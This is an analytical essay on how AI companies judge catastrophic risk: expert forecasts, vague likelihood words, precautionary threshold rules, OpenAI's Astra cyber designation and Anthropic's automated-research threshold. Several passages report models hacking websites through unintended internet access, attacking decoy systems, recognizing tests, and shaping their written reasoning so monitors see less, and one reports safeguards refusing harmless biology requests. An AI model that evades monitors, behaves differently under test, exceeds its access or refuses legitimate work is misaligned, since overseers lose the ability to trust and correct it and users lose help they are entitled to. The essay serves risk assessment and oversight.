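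The same participants had spent months exchanging arguments about the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but they still disagreed at the end. The median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI specialist 3%. The institute later found that participants' accuracy on short-term predictions was unrelated to how worried they were about the long term, so the short-term results could not show which group was right about extinction.

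These are only two panels, and the same people might do better now that they have seen how fast AI has advanced. But both panels underestimated the pace of progress, and that error can leave a company without safeguards when it needs them. If a company's experts expect a capability in five years, the company should probably plan for the possibility that its next model has it.

### How people read "unlikely"

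Companies usually publish expert judgments in words rather than numbers, which can hide disagreement about how likely something is. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the CIA's national estimates, gave the classic example. In 1951 his office wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

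Some organizations have since assigned numbers to the words, but not the same numbers:

| Scale | "Unlikely" | "Very unlikely" or "highly unlikely" |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 0–33% | 0–10% |
| US intelligence agencies | 20–45% | 5–20% |
| UK intelligence agencies | 25–35% | 10–20% |

Readers can misinterpret probability words even when an official scale defines them. In a 2014 study by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people in 24 countries read sentences from IPCC reports. They tended to interpret the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so "very unlikely" sounded too probable to them. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numerical range.

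Context also changes what a probability phrase means to readers. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox found in 1986 that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when it described a more common event, such as snow in December rather than in October. If a report calls a catastrophe "unlikely", a reader who thinks catastrophes are extremely rare may take that to mean one in 10,000, while another may take it to mean one in five, as it would in a weather forecast.

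These scales were also designed for probabilities much higher than an acceptable risk of catastrophe. The lowest band on the American scale runs from 1% to 5%, and the IPCC's lowest runs from 0 to 1%. A risk of 1 in 200 and a risk of 1 in 200,000 would get the same label on the IPCC's scale, although most regulators would treat them very differently.

### The claims in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

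Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, relies heavily on likelihood words. Its section on misaligned models makes eight numbered claims, with ratings that include "very unlikely", "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely". None of the three scales above has a band for "somewhat unlikely". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the section's definitions, which distinguish kinds of misalignment and harm. He lists no definition of a likelihood word and discusses the ratings as ordinary English.

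The argument has a mathematical form. Anthropic defines risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misalignment after safeguards, and divides most of it among three kinds of misalignment. "Pervasive" misalignment would appear across a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it occurs, times the harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* collects the ratings, which amount to this:

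| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, taken together with harm | Low, taken together with probability | Low |

The structure helps critics find the weak point. But readers can't multiply "very low" by "somewhat low" without choosing numbers, and errors in those numbers multiply. If two readers differ by a factor of three on each of three terms, their answers can differ by a factor of 27.

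Anthropic gives four arguments for its claim that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and the company's assessment of the models' alignment each suggest that it is "unlikely". An examination of how Anthropic trained the current models and experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave each suggest that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

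Four moderate arguments can justify a strong conclusion, but only if they are independent. Suppose that two of the arguments would each, on its own, move a neutral observer from 50% to 20% ("unlikely"), and the other two would each move that observer from 50% to 35% ("somewhat unlikely"). If the arguments are independent, their odds multiply: 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 is about 0.018, a probability of just under 2%. If all four are the same argument in different forms, the probability stays at about 20%.

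The four arguments are connected through Anthropic's first claim, that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight on purpose. Much of the later reasoning is "we would have seen it", which works only if models can't hide what they are doing. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if the first were false. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is false, and that all four arguments would then be worthless, leaving the observer at 50% instead of 2%. The overall probability becomes 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 12%. That is "very unlikely" on the American scale but not on the IPCC's, and about 10 of the 12 percentage points come from the chance that the first claim is wrong.

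The evidence for that claim is that the models did badly in tests of reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he has doubts about the evidence because a model with strong covert abilities might recognize the tests. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehavior. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only through a large review prompted by the events at OpenAI. The post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* also treats the claim about covert capabilities as the most important of the eight.

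A sequence of steps that must all succeed has the opposite problem, because the whole sequence is less likely than any single step. As part of its case that safeguards would prevent harm, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would likely make several attempts, that many of these would likely happen where the company monitors, that staff would likely detect at least one, and that they would likely then stop the harm. If "likely" means 80% at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%. For the sequence to reach 80%, each step needs about 95%.

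The probabilities also have to be consistent with one another. Anthropic rates harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Mowshowitz disagrees, because if such misalignment existed and nobody knew, the company's monitoring would already have failed. The estimate should reflect how well safeguards would work in that situation, which may be much worse than how well they work on average.

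Two of the remaining claims depend almost entirely on judgment. One is that the threat modeling is sufficient, meaning that the eight routes to catastrophe Anthropic considered cover nearly all the risk. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic worked out its answers with these eight routes in mind, so its success with them is weak evidence of how it would handle one it had not thought of. The other claim is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". Mowshowitz points out that the overall risk then can't be "very low", since the total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

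Anthropic did raise its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low", but it attributed the change instead to increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise an estimate. Suppose a company is 90% sure that its reasoning is sound and the risk is 1 in 10,000, but thinks the risk would be 1 in 100 if the reasoning were wrong. The overall risk is then about 1 in 900, more than ten times the first figure. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" represents a tenfold increase or a 20% increase.

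### Opinion or evidence

A skeptic could object that these judgements are not evidence, because the experts have no record of predicting AI catastrophes, nobody scores their answers, and many of them work for the company whose product they are judging. For example, Anthropic based its February 2026 claims about automated research partly on an internal survey on the use of its models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Outsiders can also draw a different conclusion from much of the same material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

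The usual defence of expert judgment is that a company has to decide anyway and has nothing better to use. A test score can't show whether the threat model behind the test is realistic. If a company applied a fixed cut-off instead of using expert judgment, it would still be relying on the judgment of whoever chose the cut-off, and it would be ignoring anything learned since.

Expert judgment is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify leaving it unscored. Experts can't build a track record of predicting catastrophes, but they can build one on the smaller questions their conclusions depend on. Before an uplift trial, a company could ask its biologists to predict the result. It could also ask staff who believe monitoring would catch a misaligned model to predict how many of 50 planted violations it will detect, then run the test. Predictions about the next model's scores could be checked within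 months.

The 2022 tournament suggests that such a record might not show who is right about the largest risks, and someone who predicts laboratory trials accurately can still be bad at predicting what terrorists will do. But the record could show that a specialist's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, and it would give the chief executive a reason other than seniority or confidence to trust one adviser over another. Until companies keep such records, an expert's reasons deserve more weight than the expert's rating, because other people can check whether a protocol would fail at a certain step or whether monitoring covers a certain system, but they can't check a rating of "unlikely".

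Companies could also publish the spread of private estimates next to the word they chose. If ten reviewers all put a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5,000, "very unlikely" summarizes their view fairly. If nine say 1 in 5,000 and one says 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 100, almost entirely because of one person. The board should hear that person's reasons before the company releases the model.

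## Deciding when a threshold cannot be ruled out

Tests and expert reviews often end without showing whether a model has reached a threshold. For example, one score may fall just below its cut-off while another falls above, and the specialists may disagree about which to believe. The company still has to decide whether to apply the safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used a precautionary rule that treats a model as above the threshold if the evidence can't show that it is below.

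By 2025, Anthropic's policy required it to apply stricter safeguards to any model that had reached a threshold and to any model it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" one. OpenAI's framework is less explicit. It calls for work on safeguards to start once a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", even before a formal finding. But it doesn't specify what to do if OpenAI still hasn't determined whether the model crosses the threshold when it is ready for release, so OpenAI has had to decide that case by case.

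### Why the rule needs no calibrated probability

Suppose that safeguards for a new model cost $50 million. They would avert $10 billion of harm on average if the model is over the threshold, and nothing if it is under. The safeguards are worth buying if *p* × $10 billion is more than $50 million, where *p* is the probability that the model is over the threshold, so the break-even value of *p* is 0.5%. All figures are illustrative.

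Now suppose that a panel of experts gives estimates of *p* from 1% to 30%. They disagree by a factor of 30, but every estimate is above 0.5%, so they all favor the safeguards. Nobody has to find out which expert is well calibrated, because the answer wouldn't change the decision. If the safeguards would avert only $500 million, break-even rises to 10% and the same panel splits:

| | Safeguards avert $10 billion | Safeguards avert $500 million |
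|---|---|---|
| Break-even probability | 0.5% | 10% |
| Expected benefit if *p* is 1% | $100 million | $5 million |
| Expected benefit if *p* is 30% | $3 billion | $150 million |
| Experts in favor at a cost of $50 million | All | Only those above 10% |

The rule therefore works best when safeguards are cheap compared with the harm they would avert. It still depends on one probability, because the $10 billion is an average that reflects how likely an attack is and how often the safeguards would stop it. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a 1-in-100 chance that the safeguards prevent one is worth $10 billion. A 1-in-10,000 chance is worth only $100 million, which puts break-even at 50%, and then even the most worried expert on the panel would vote against. Companies roughly estimate this probability when they set the threshold. If they set it too low, they will pay for safeguards that avert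 very little harm under the precautionary rule.

No test brings the probability that a model is over a threshold to zero, so a reasonable standard for ruling out the threshold is that the evidence brings that probability below break-even. In the earlier example, failing an easy test cut a model's chance of being over the threshold from 20% to about 1.6%. That is low enough if break-even is 10%, but not if it is 0.5%. Failing a second, independent test of the same kind would cut the chance to about 0.1%, which would be low enough in both cases.

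### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed with ASL-3 safeguards. The earlier ASL-2 safeguards included training models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protecting the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 requires stronger defenses against misuse and theft, including by sophisticated attackers without state backing.

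Anthropic called its decision to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional". It had found that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4 in the way it had been for every previous model, but it had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold. In the same announcement, Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and the need for the next level, ASL-4, for Opus 4. Opus 4's uplift in the weapon-planning trial was just below Anthropic's cut-off, so a model did not have to exceed that cut-off for Anthropic to apply ASL-3.

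Anthropic could act quickly because it had built the safeguards early. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began implementing them when its most recent model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. That model did not need them, but the company expected that one released soon might. Without that preparation, being cautious about Opus 4 would have meant delaying the release until the safeguards were ready. The delay would have made caution more burdensome and so raised the break-even probability, which is why a company that prepares early can act on weaker evidence.

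OpenAI made its first High designation in biology two months later, for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run commands on a computer. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen a precautionary approach. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections. The protections included refusals and a system that flagged suspicious requests for expert review. OpenAI then used almost the same wording to explain why it treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High.

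*Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and recommends that other developers do the same. But AI Lab Watch's critique, *ChatGPT Agent*, points out that the agent scored about as well on OpenAI's tests as older models such as o3, which OpenAI had released in April without a High designation. If those scores could not rule out the danger in July, they probably could not have done so in April either. OpenAI might answer that the agent's tools made it more useful to an attacker than its scores suggested. Otherwise, the company must have raised its standard for ruling out danger between the two releases. It would then have started to apply the precautionary rule when its safeguards were ready, possibly some time after the evidence first became inconclusive.

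Neither company had settled the question for its newest models more than a year later. Anthropic was still unsure about Claude Mythos 5.1 and known weapons, and in September 2026 OpenAI again treated a new model, GPT-6 Astra, as High in biology as a precaution. When OpenAI counted refusals as successes, Astra exceeded the cut-offs on three of the four tests, but OpenAI thought two of those three might be saturated. It added that further laboratory studies of uplift might change its conclusion.

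### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools but without human intervention, it can find flaws and develop zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened, real-world critical systems. Zero-day exploits are working attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, and hardened systems are ones whose owners have added protections against attack. The second condition is that, given only a high-level goal, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

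OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused work, expanded its monitoring, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

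On 18 August, OpenAI gave more detail about the monitoring. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This applies the same precautionary rule to a single alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

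Not all of the pauses that summer came from the capability threshold. OpenAI attributes the two-week halt in training to the breach of Hugging Face, although the halt covered some of Astra's training too. The events overlapped as follows:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face breach | Paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, and held back larger runs for future versions of Astra |
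| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and restricted work with Astra |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned run was on hold and that many other workloads remained paused |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI gathered more evidence in the weeks after 7 August. Because Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was suspect, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra turned far more of these into working attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another internal test, Astra broke into ten of 22 targets inspired by software in OpenAI's own systems, while Sol broke into one.

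The most direct evidence came from the tests that OpenAI's experts supervised. Besides breaking into the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control of it within 12 hours. Astra also solved 86 of the 226 challenges that Irregular gave it on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Its successes included attacks on phones, cloud databases and browsers.

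These results are strong evidence that Astra can work without human help, but weaker evidence that it meets the threshold's "many" and "hardened" conditions. OpenAI describes only two targets in its expert-led tests, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. Unlike its discussion of the biology tests, OpenAI's discussion of the cybersecurity tests gives no score at which a model becomes Critical. Someone could have concluded from the same evidence that Astra was close to the threshold but not over it. OpenAI resolved the doubt against its own commercial interest, which makes the finding more credible.

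It is less clear that OpenAI followed its framework afterwards. The framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a "Critical standard". OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It was rewriting the April 2025 version when Astra reached Critical, but that version was still in force, and its appendix describes safeguards only for High.

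OpenAI could argue that the controls it announced in August were the missing standard, and that work that met them could continue. On a stricter reading, "halt" means stopping everything, and a standard is meant to settle the requirements before the company has the model and wants to release it. This reading fits the wording better, but OpenAI's might still serve the rule's purpose if the controls were strong enough to prevent theft and escape.

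### What "sufficiently minimize" meant

OpenAI released Astra after concluding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Under the company's framework, staff identify how severe harm could happen and choose safeguards against each possibility. They also decide how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach. The Safety Advisory Group then considers the model's capabilities, the threat models, the evidence on the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. The group can recommend release if it is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient.

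For Astra, OpenAI had to cover two dangers: people using the model to attack others, and the model taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. Its public evidence for the main safeguards, along with their limits, is roughly this:

| Safeguard | Evidence that it works | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Training Astra to refuse harmful requests | It refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, up from 59% for Sol | OpenAI's further searches found new jailbreaks, which it then addressed |
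| Reserving advanced functions for vetted defenders | Astra completed 2.4% of exploit-building tasks with standard access and 92% with vetted access | Attackers may take over a vetted account |
| Training Astra to stay within its limits | It never attacked the decoy systems that OpenAI set up, while Sol tried in 56% of tests | Astra often recognizes tests |
| Monitoring its reasoning and actions | When OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy, a monitor that could see its actions caught every successful attack | The monitor used in the released product may miss misbehavior or intervene too late |

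OpenAI also hired four private companies to look for jailbreaks, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. These testers could see which safeguards had blocked them. OpenAI's own testers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, and one part of their automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. Ordinary attackers have none of this information, so the failure to find a severe jailbreak is better evidence that the safeguards work than it would be if the testers had used only the public product.

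Still, OpenAI had found this kind of evidence insufficient on 7 August, when it would not assume that Astra lacked a dangerous ability just because nobody had fully demonstrated it. By 3 September, the company was relying partly on the absence of any demonstrated severe way around the safeguards. Both conclusions depend on how hard people looked, and new jailbreaks tend to appear after release, when many more people are looking for them.

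The evidence on monitoring is the most worrying. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. In AISI's tests, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and it ran out of time to finish testing the model as an agent. OpenAI describes monitoring as a second layer behind the model's own good behavior. But the evidence for good behavior comes largely from tests that Astra may have recognized as tests, and a model that knows when it is being watched could look safe on both layers.

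The break-even argument can't settle whether the safeguards were good enough. Once OpenAI had decided that Astra was over the threshold, *p* was close to 100%, and the remaining uncertainty was about how much risk the safeguards left. Suppose the unprotected model would cause $10.5 billion of harm on average and the safeguards avert $10 billion. They are clearly worth buying, but $500 million of expected harm remains. Another safeguard costing $50 million would be worth adding if it removed more than a tenth of the remaining harm. To apply this reasoning, the company needs a rough estimate of that harm, and nobody knows how to calibrate that sort of estimate.

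OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report should contain an assessment of the residual risk, because the framework requires one. The public summary omits both that assessment and the levels each safeguard had to reach. When the framework came out, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" even for High. For Astra, "sufficiently minimize" meant that the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leaders looked at several imperfect layers of protection and judged the remaining risk acceptable. They may well have been right, but OpenAI hasn't published enough for anyone else to tell.

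### What the rule costs when it is wrong

The precautionary designations of 2025 may have been false alarms. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices from models of that period, although Zhang and colleagues found large gains in work on a computer. Even if the designations were false alarms, that would not show that the decisions to make them were wrong. If safeguards break even at a 0.5% probability that a model is over the threshold, they are worth applying even when the company expects 199 false alarms for every model that is over it.

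Safeguards hinder legitimate users even when the model turns out not to need them. In SecureBio's tests, the safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. A biologist with legitimate questions would therefore be refused about once in 21 requests instead of once in 100, if those requests resembled SecureBio's. OpenAI also warned that its new cybersecurity and monitoring safeguards would sometimes interrupt long tasks and work with no obvious connection to security.

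In cybersecurity, the safeguards can also cause some of the harm they are supposed to prevent. Defenders use exploits to check which flaws are dangerous enough to fix first, and without vetted access they can hardly use Astra for this. Suppose the restrictions leave flaws unfixed, and the resulting break-ins cost the public $1 billion. The total cost of the safeguards then rises from $50 million to $1.05 billion, and the break-even probability rises from 0.5% to 10.5%. The panel that had agreed on the safeguards would now be split. OpenAI's program for vetted defenders reduces this cost, but at launch only a small group of testers had access to the advanced functions.

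The opposite mistake is to treat a model as safe when it isn't. The breach of Hugging Face shows that this can happen even without a release. OpenAI had not designated any model Critical at the time, and its monitoring did not yet cover all training and testing with tools. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards already in its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the company had suitable safeguards but had not applied them to the model that needed them.

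The two mistakes also differ in how easily a company can correct them. It can relax safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, but it can't undo an epidemic or recover stolen weights. This is a good argument for caution, as long as the company does relax the safeguards when the evidence allows. OpenAI has said that further laboratory studies could change its precautionary designation in biology, but Astra's system card doesn't specify what result would be enough.

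## A worked case: Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Since October 2024, Anthropic has had a threshold for models that speed up AI research. It has reworded the threshold four times, and in November 2026 it announced that the threshold had been met. The threshold involves no attacker, but the worry is that models that help build their successors could improve so quickly that other dangers, such as new biological weapons, would arrive before anyone had safeguards ready.

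### An entry-level researcher and a staff survey

The first version of the threshold covered models that could "significantly advance AI development". In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work. It would reach the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute.

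An entry-level researcher seems a practical standard, since Anthropic employs such people and knows what they do. The company could test models on parts of the job, such as making a program run faster, but models were saturating those tests. Doing well on them also didn't show that a model could do the rest of the job, such as deciding what to try next and noticing after two weeks that an early result was wrong.

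On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

One of these assessments was a survey asking Anthropic staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In May, METR (2026) concluded in the summary of its original review that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

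The small sample matters here because the company wanted to rule out the possibility that the model could do the job. If a fifth of the research staff thought it could, a survey of ten people would still have an 11% chance of finding nobody who thought so. The people who answer "yes" may also be the ones who have worked out how to use the model best, so a single "yes" could deserve more attention than the average.

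METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

Anthropic supplemented its subjective assessments with a report on the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the model was below the AI R&D-4 threshold. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised such a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than that one. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing goals of their own and explain how it had reduced them.

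### Two ways to meet the present threshold

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy and stopped using an entry-level researcher as the point of comparison. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, which is easier to study and probably suits current models best. It considers the threshold met in either of two cases.

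The first test is whether Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The allowance for cost is sensible because AI gets cheaper. If efficiency tripled every year, as in an example elsewhere in Anthropic's policy, a fivefold difference would disappear in about 18 months. The test is still very demanding, because a model that could replace every entry-level researcher, but nobody else, would have crossed the lower threshold of 2025 and would not meet this one.

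The second case is acceleration, and it has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, for example.
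- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The conditions have different standards of proof. Anthropic has to observe or expect the doubling, but automation only has to be a plausible cause of it. The doubling probably should have the stricter standard, since a company can measure its rate of progress much more easily than it can explain it.

### Why doubling progress means an 81-fold increase

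Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean making two years of progress, at the baseline rate, in one year. In its example, a baseline year triples both the computing power used for training and the efficiency of the algorithms, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a company that achieves an 81-fold increase in one year has doubled its rate of progress. Doubling the yearly factor from 9 to 18 would fall far short, because each year's growth multiplies the last.

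Suppose that AI speeds up algorithmic progress but the supply of computing power still only triples each year. Better algorithms then have to provide the other factor of 27, which is three years' progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Doubling the overall rate therefore means tripling the rate at which algorithms improve.

Making researchers more productive is a further step removed. They find better algorithms by trying out ideas, and the experiments need computing power too. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labor and computing power for experiments are equally important. The rate at which algorithms improve is then proportional to the square root of labor times computing power. If only the labor increases, it has to increase ninefold to triple that rate. Combining this model with Anthropic's example gives the following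 figures:

| Researchers' speed | Rate of algorithmic progress | Overall rate of progress | Yearly growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1× | 1× | 9-fold |
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× | 14-fold |
| 4× | 2× | 1.5× | 27-fold |
| 9× | 3× | 2× | 81-fold |
| 12× | 3.5× | 2.2× | 135-fold |

Doubling researchers' productivity thus raises the overall rate of progress by only about 20%. Cotra herself estimates that researchers must work roughly four to nine times as fast for progress to double at first. She thinks the figure may be about ten by now, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but she calls this very uncertain. The square root is also an assumption. If experiments needed hardly any computing power, tripling researchers' speed would be enough to double progress.

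Cotra compares the effect to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate their work.

### The changes of April and July 2026

The February version of the policy referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which could mean doubling either overall AI progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress, and said that the clarification did not significantly change the substance of the policy.

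Under the assumptions in the table, researchers would have to work twice as fast to meet the threshold on one reading and nine times as fast on the other. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. But even if it overstated the gain by a factor of four, engineers' productivity would have doubled. On the lower reading, which Anthropic ruled out in April, the company might well have met the threshold by the summer.

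In July Anthropic decided that AI doubling the rate of progress would not count toward the threshold if it only offset a slowdown from other causes. Suppose new ideas become so hard to find that progress without AI would fall to half its old rate, and AI tools restore it. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what it would otherwise have been, but the company is improving its models no faster than before. Anthropic argued that if other causes kept slowing progress as much as AI sped it up, the trend might well continue without accelerating. It intends the threshold to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which each generation of models speeds up work on the next, and it admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

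The exclusion fits that purpose, but it leaves out another worrying situation. A company in this position would depend on AI for half its progress, so it would struggle to stop using the models if it began to distrust them. The rate of progress could also jump if a bottleneck went away, for example if the company got a large new supply of chips. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned systems covers part of this danger, since it takes account of how heavily people rely on the models.

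### How much faster Anthropic's research had become

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report rated the risk from automated research as low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, the company expressed noticeably less confidence in this rating than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests. The question had therefore become how fast the company's models were improving.

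In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true factor was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

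In its 5 November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that these models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Both can be true because the threshold concerns how fast models improve. Models can improve alarmingly fast while still being too weak, or too well controlled, to cause a catastrophe. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

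On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study of how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen people. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

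The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

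Anthropic had published lower estimates earlier in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces how they rose as more models became part of the calculation. The available figures measure two different things:

| What the figure describes | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Overall progress, system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5× |
| Overall progress, system card for a Haiku model | About 1.7× |
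| Overall progress, METR's analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Overall progress, METR's analysis of all developers' models | 1.4× |
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8× |
| Staff members' estimates of their own speed, October 2026 | About 12× |

The last figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In Cotra's model, researchers who work 12 times as fast would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast, so the polls and the benchmarks may be consistent. But a model with a different exponent would give a different answer, and people who enjoy a new tool may well overestimate how much it helps them. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try many more.

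The 95% interval around 1.9 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, but Anthropic may have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

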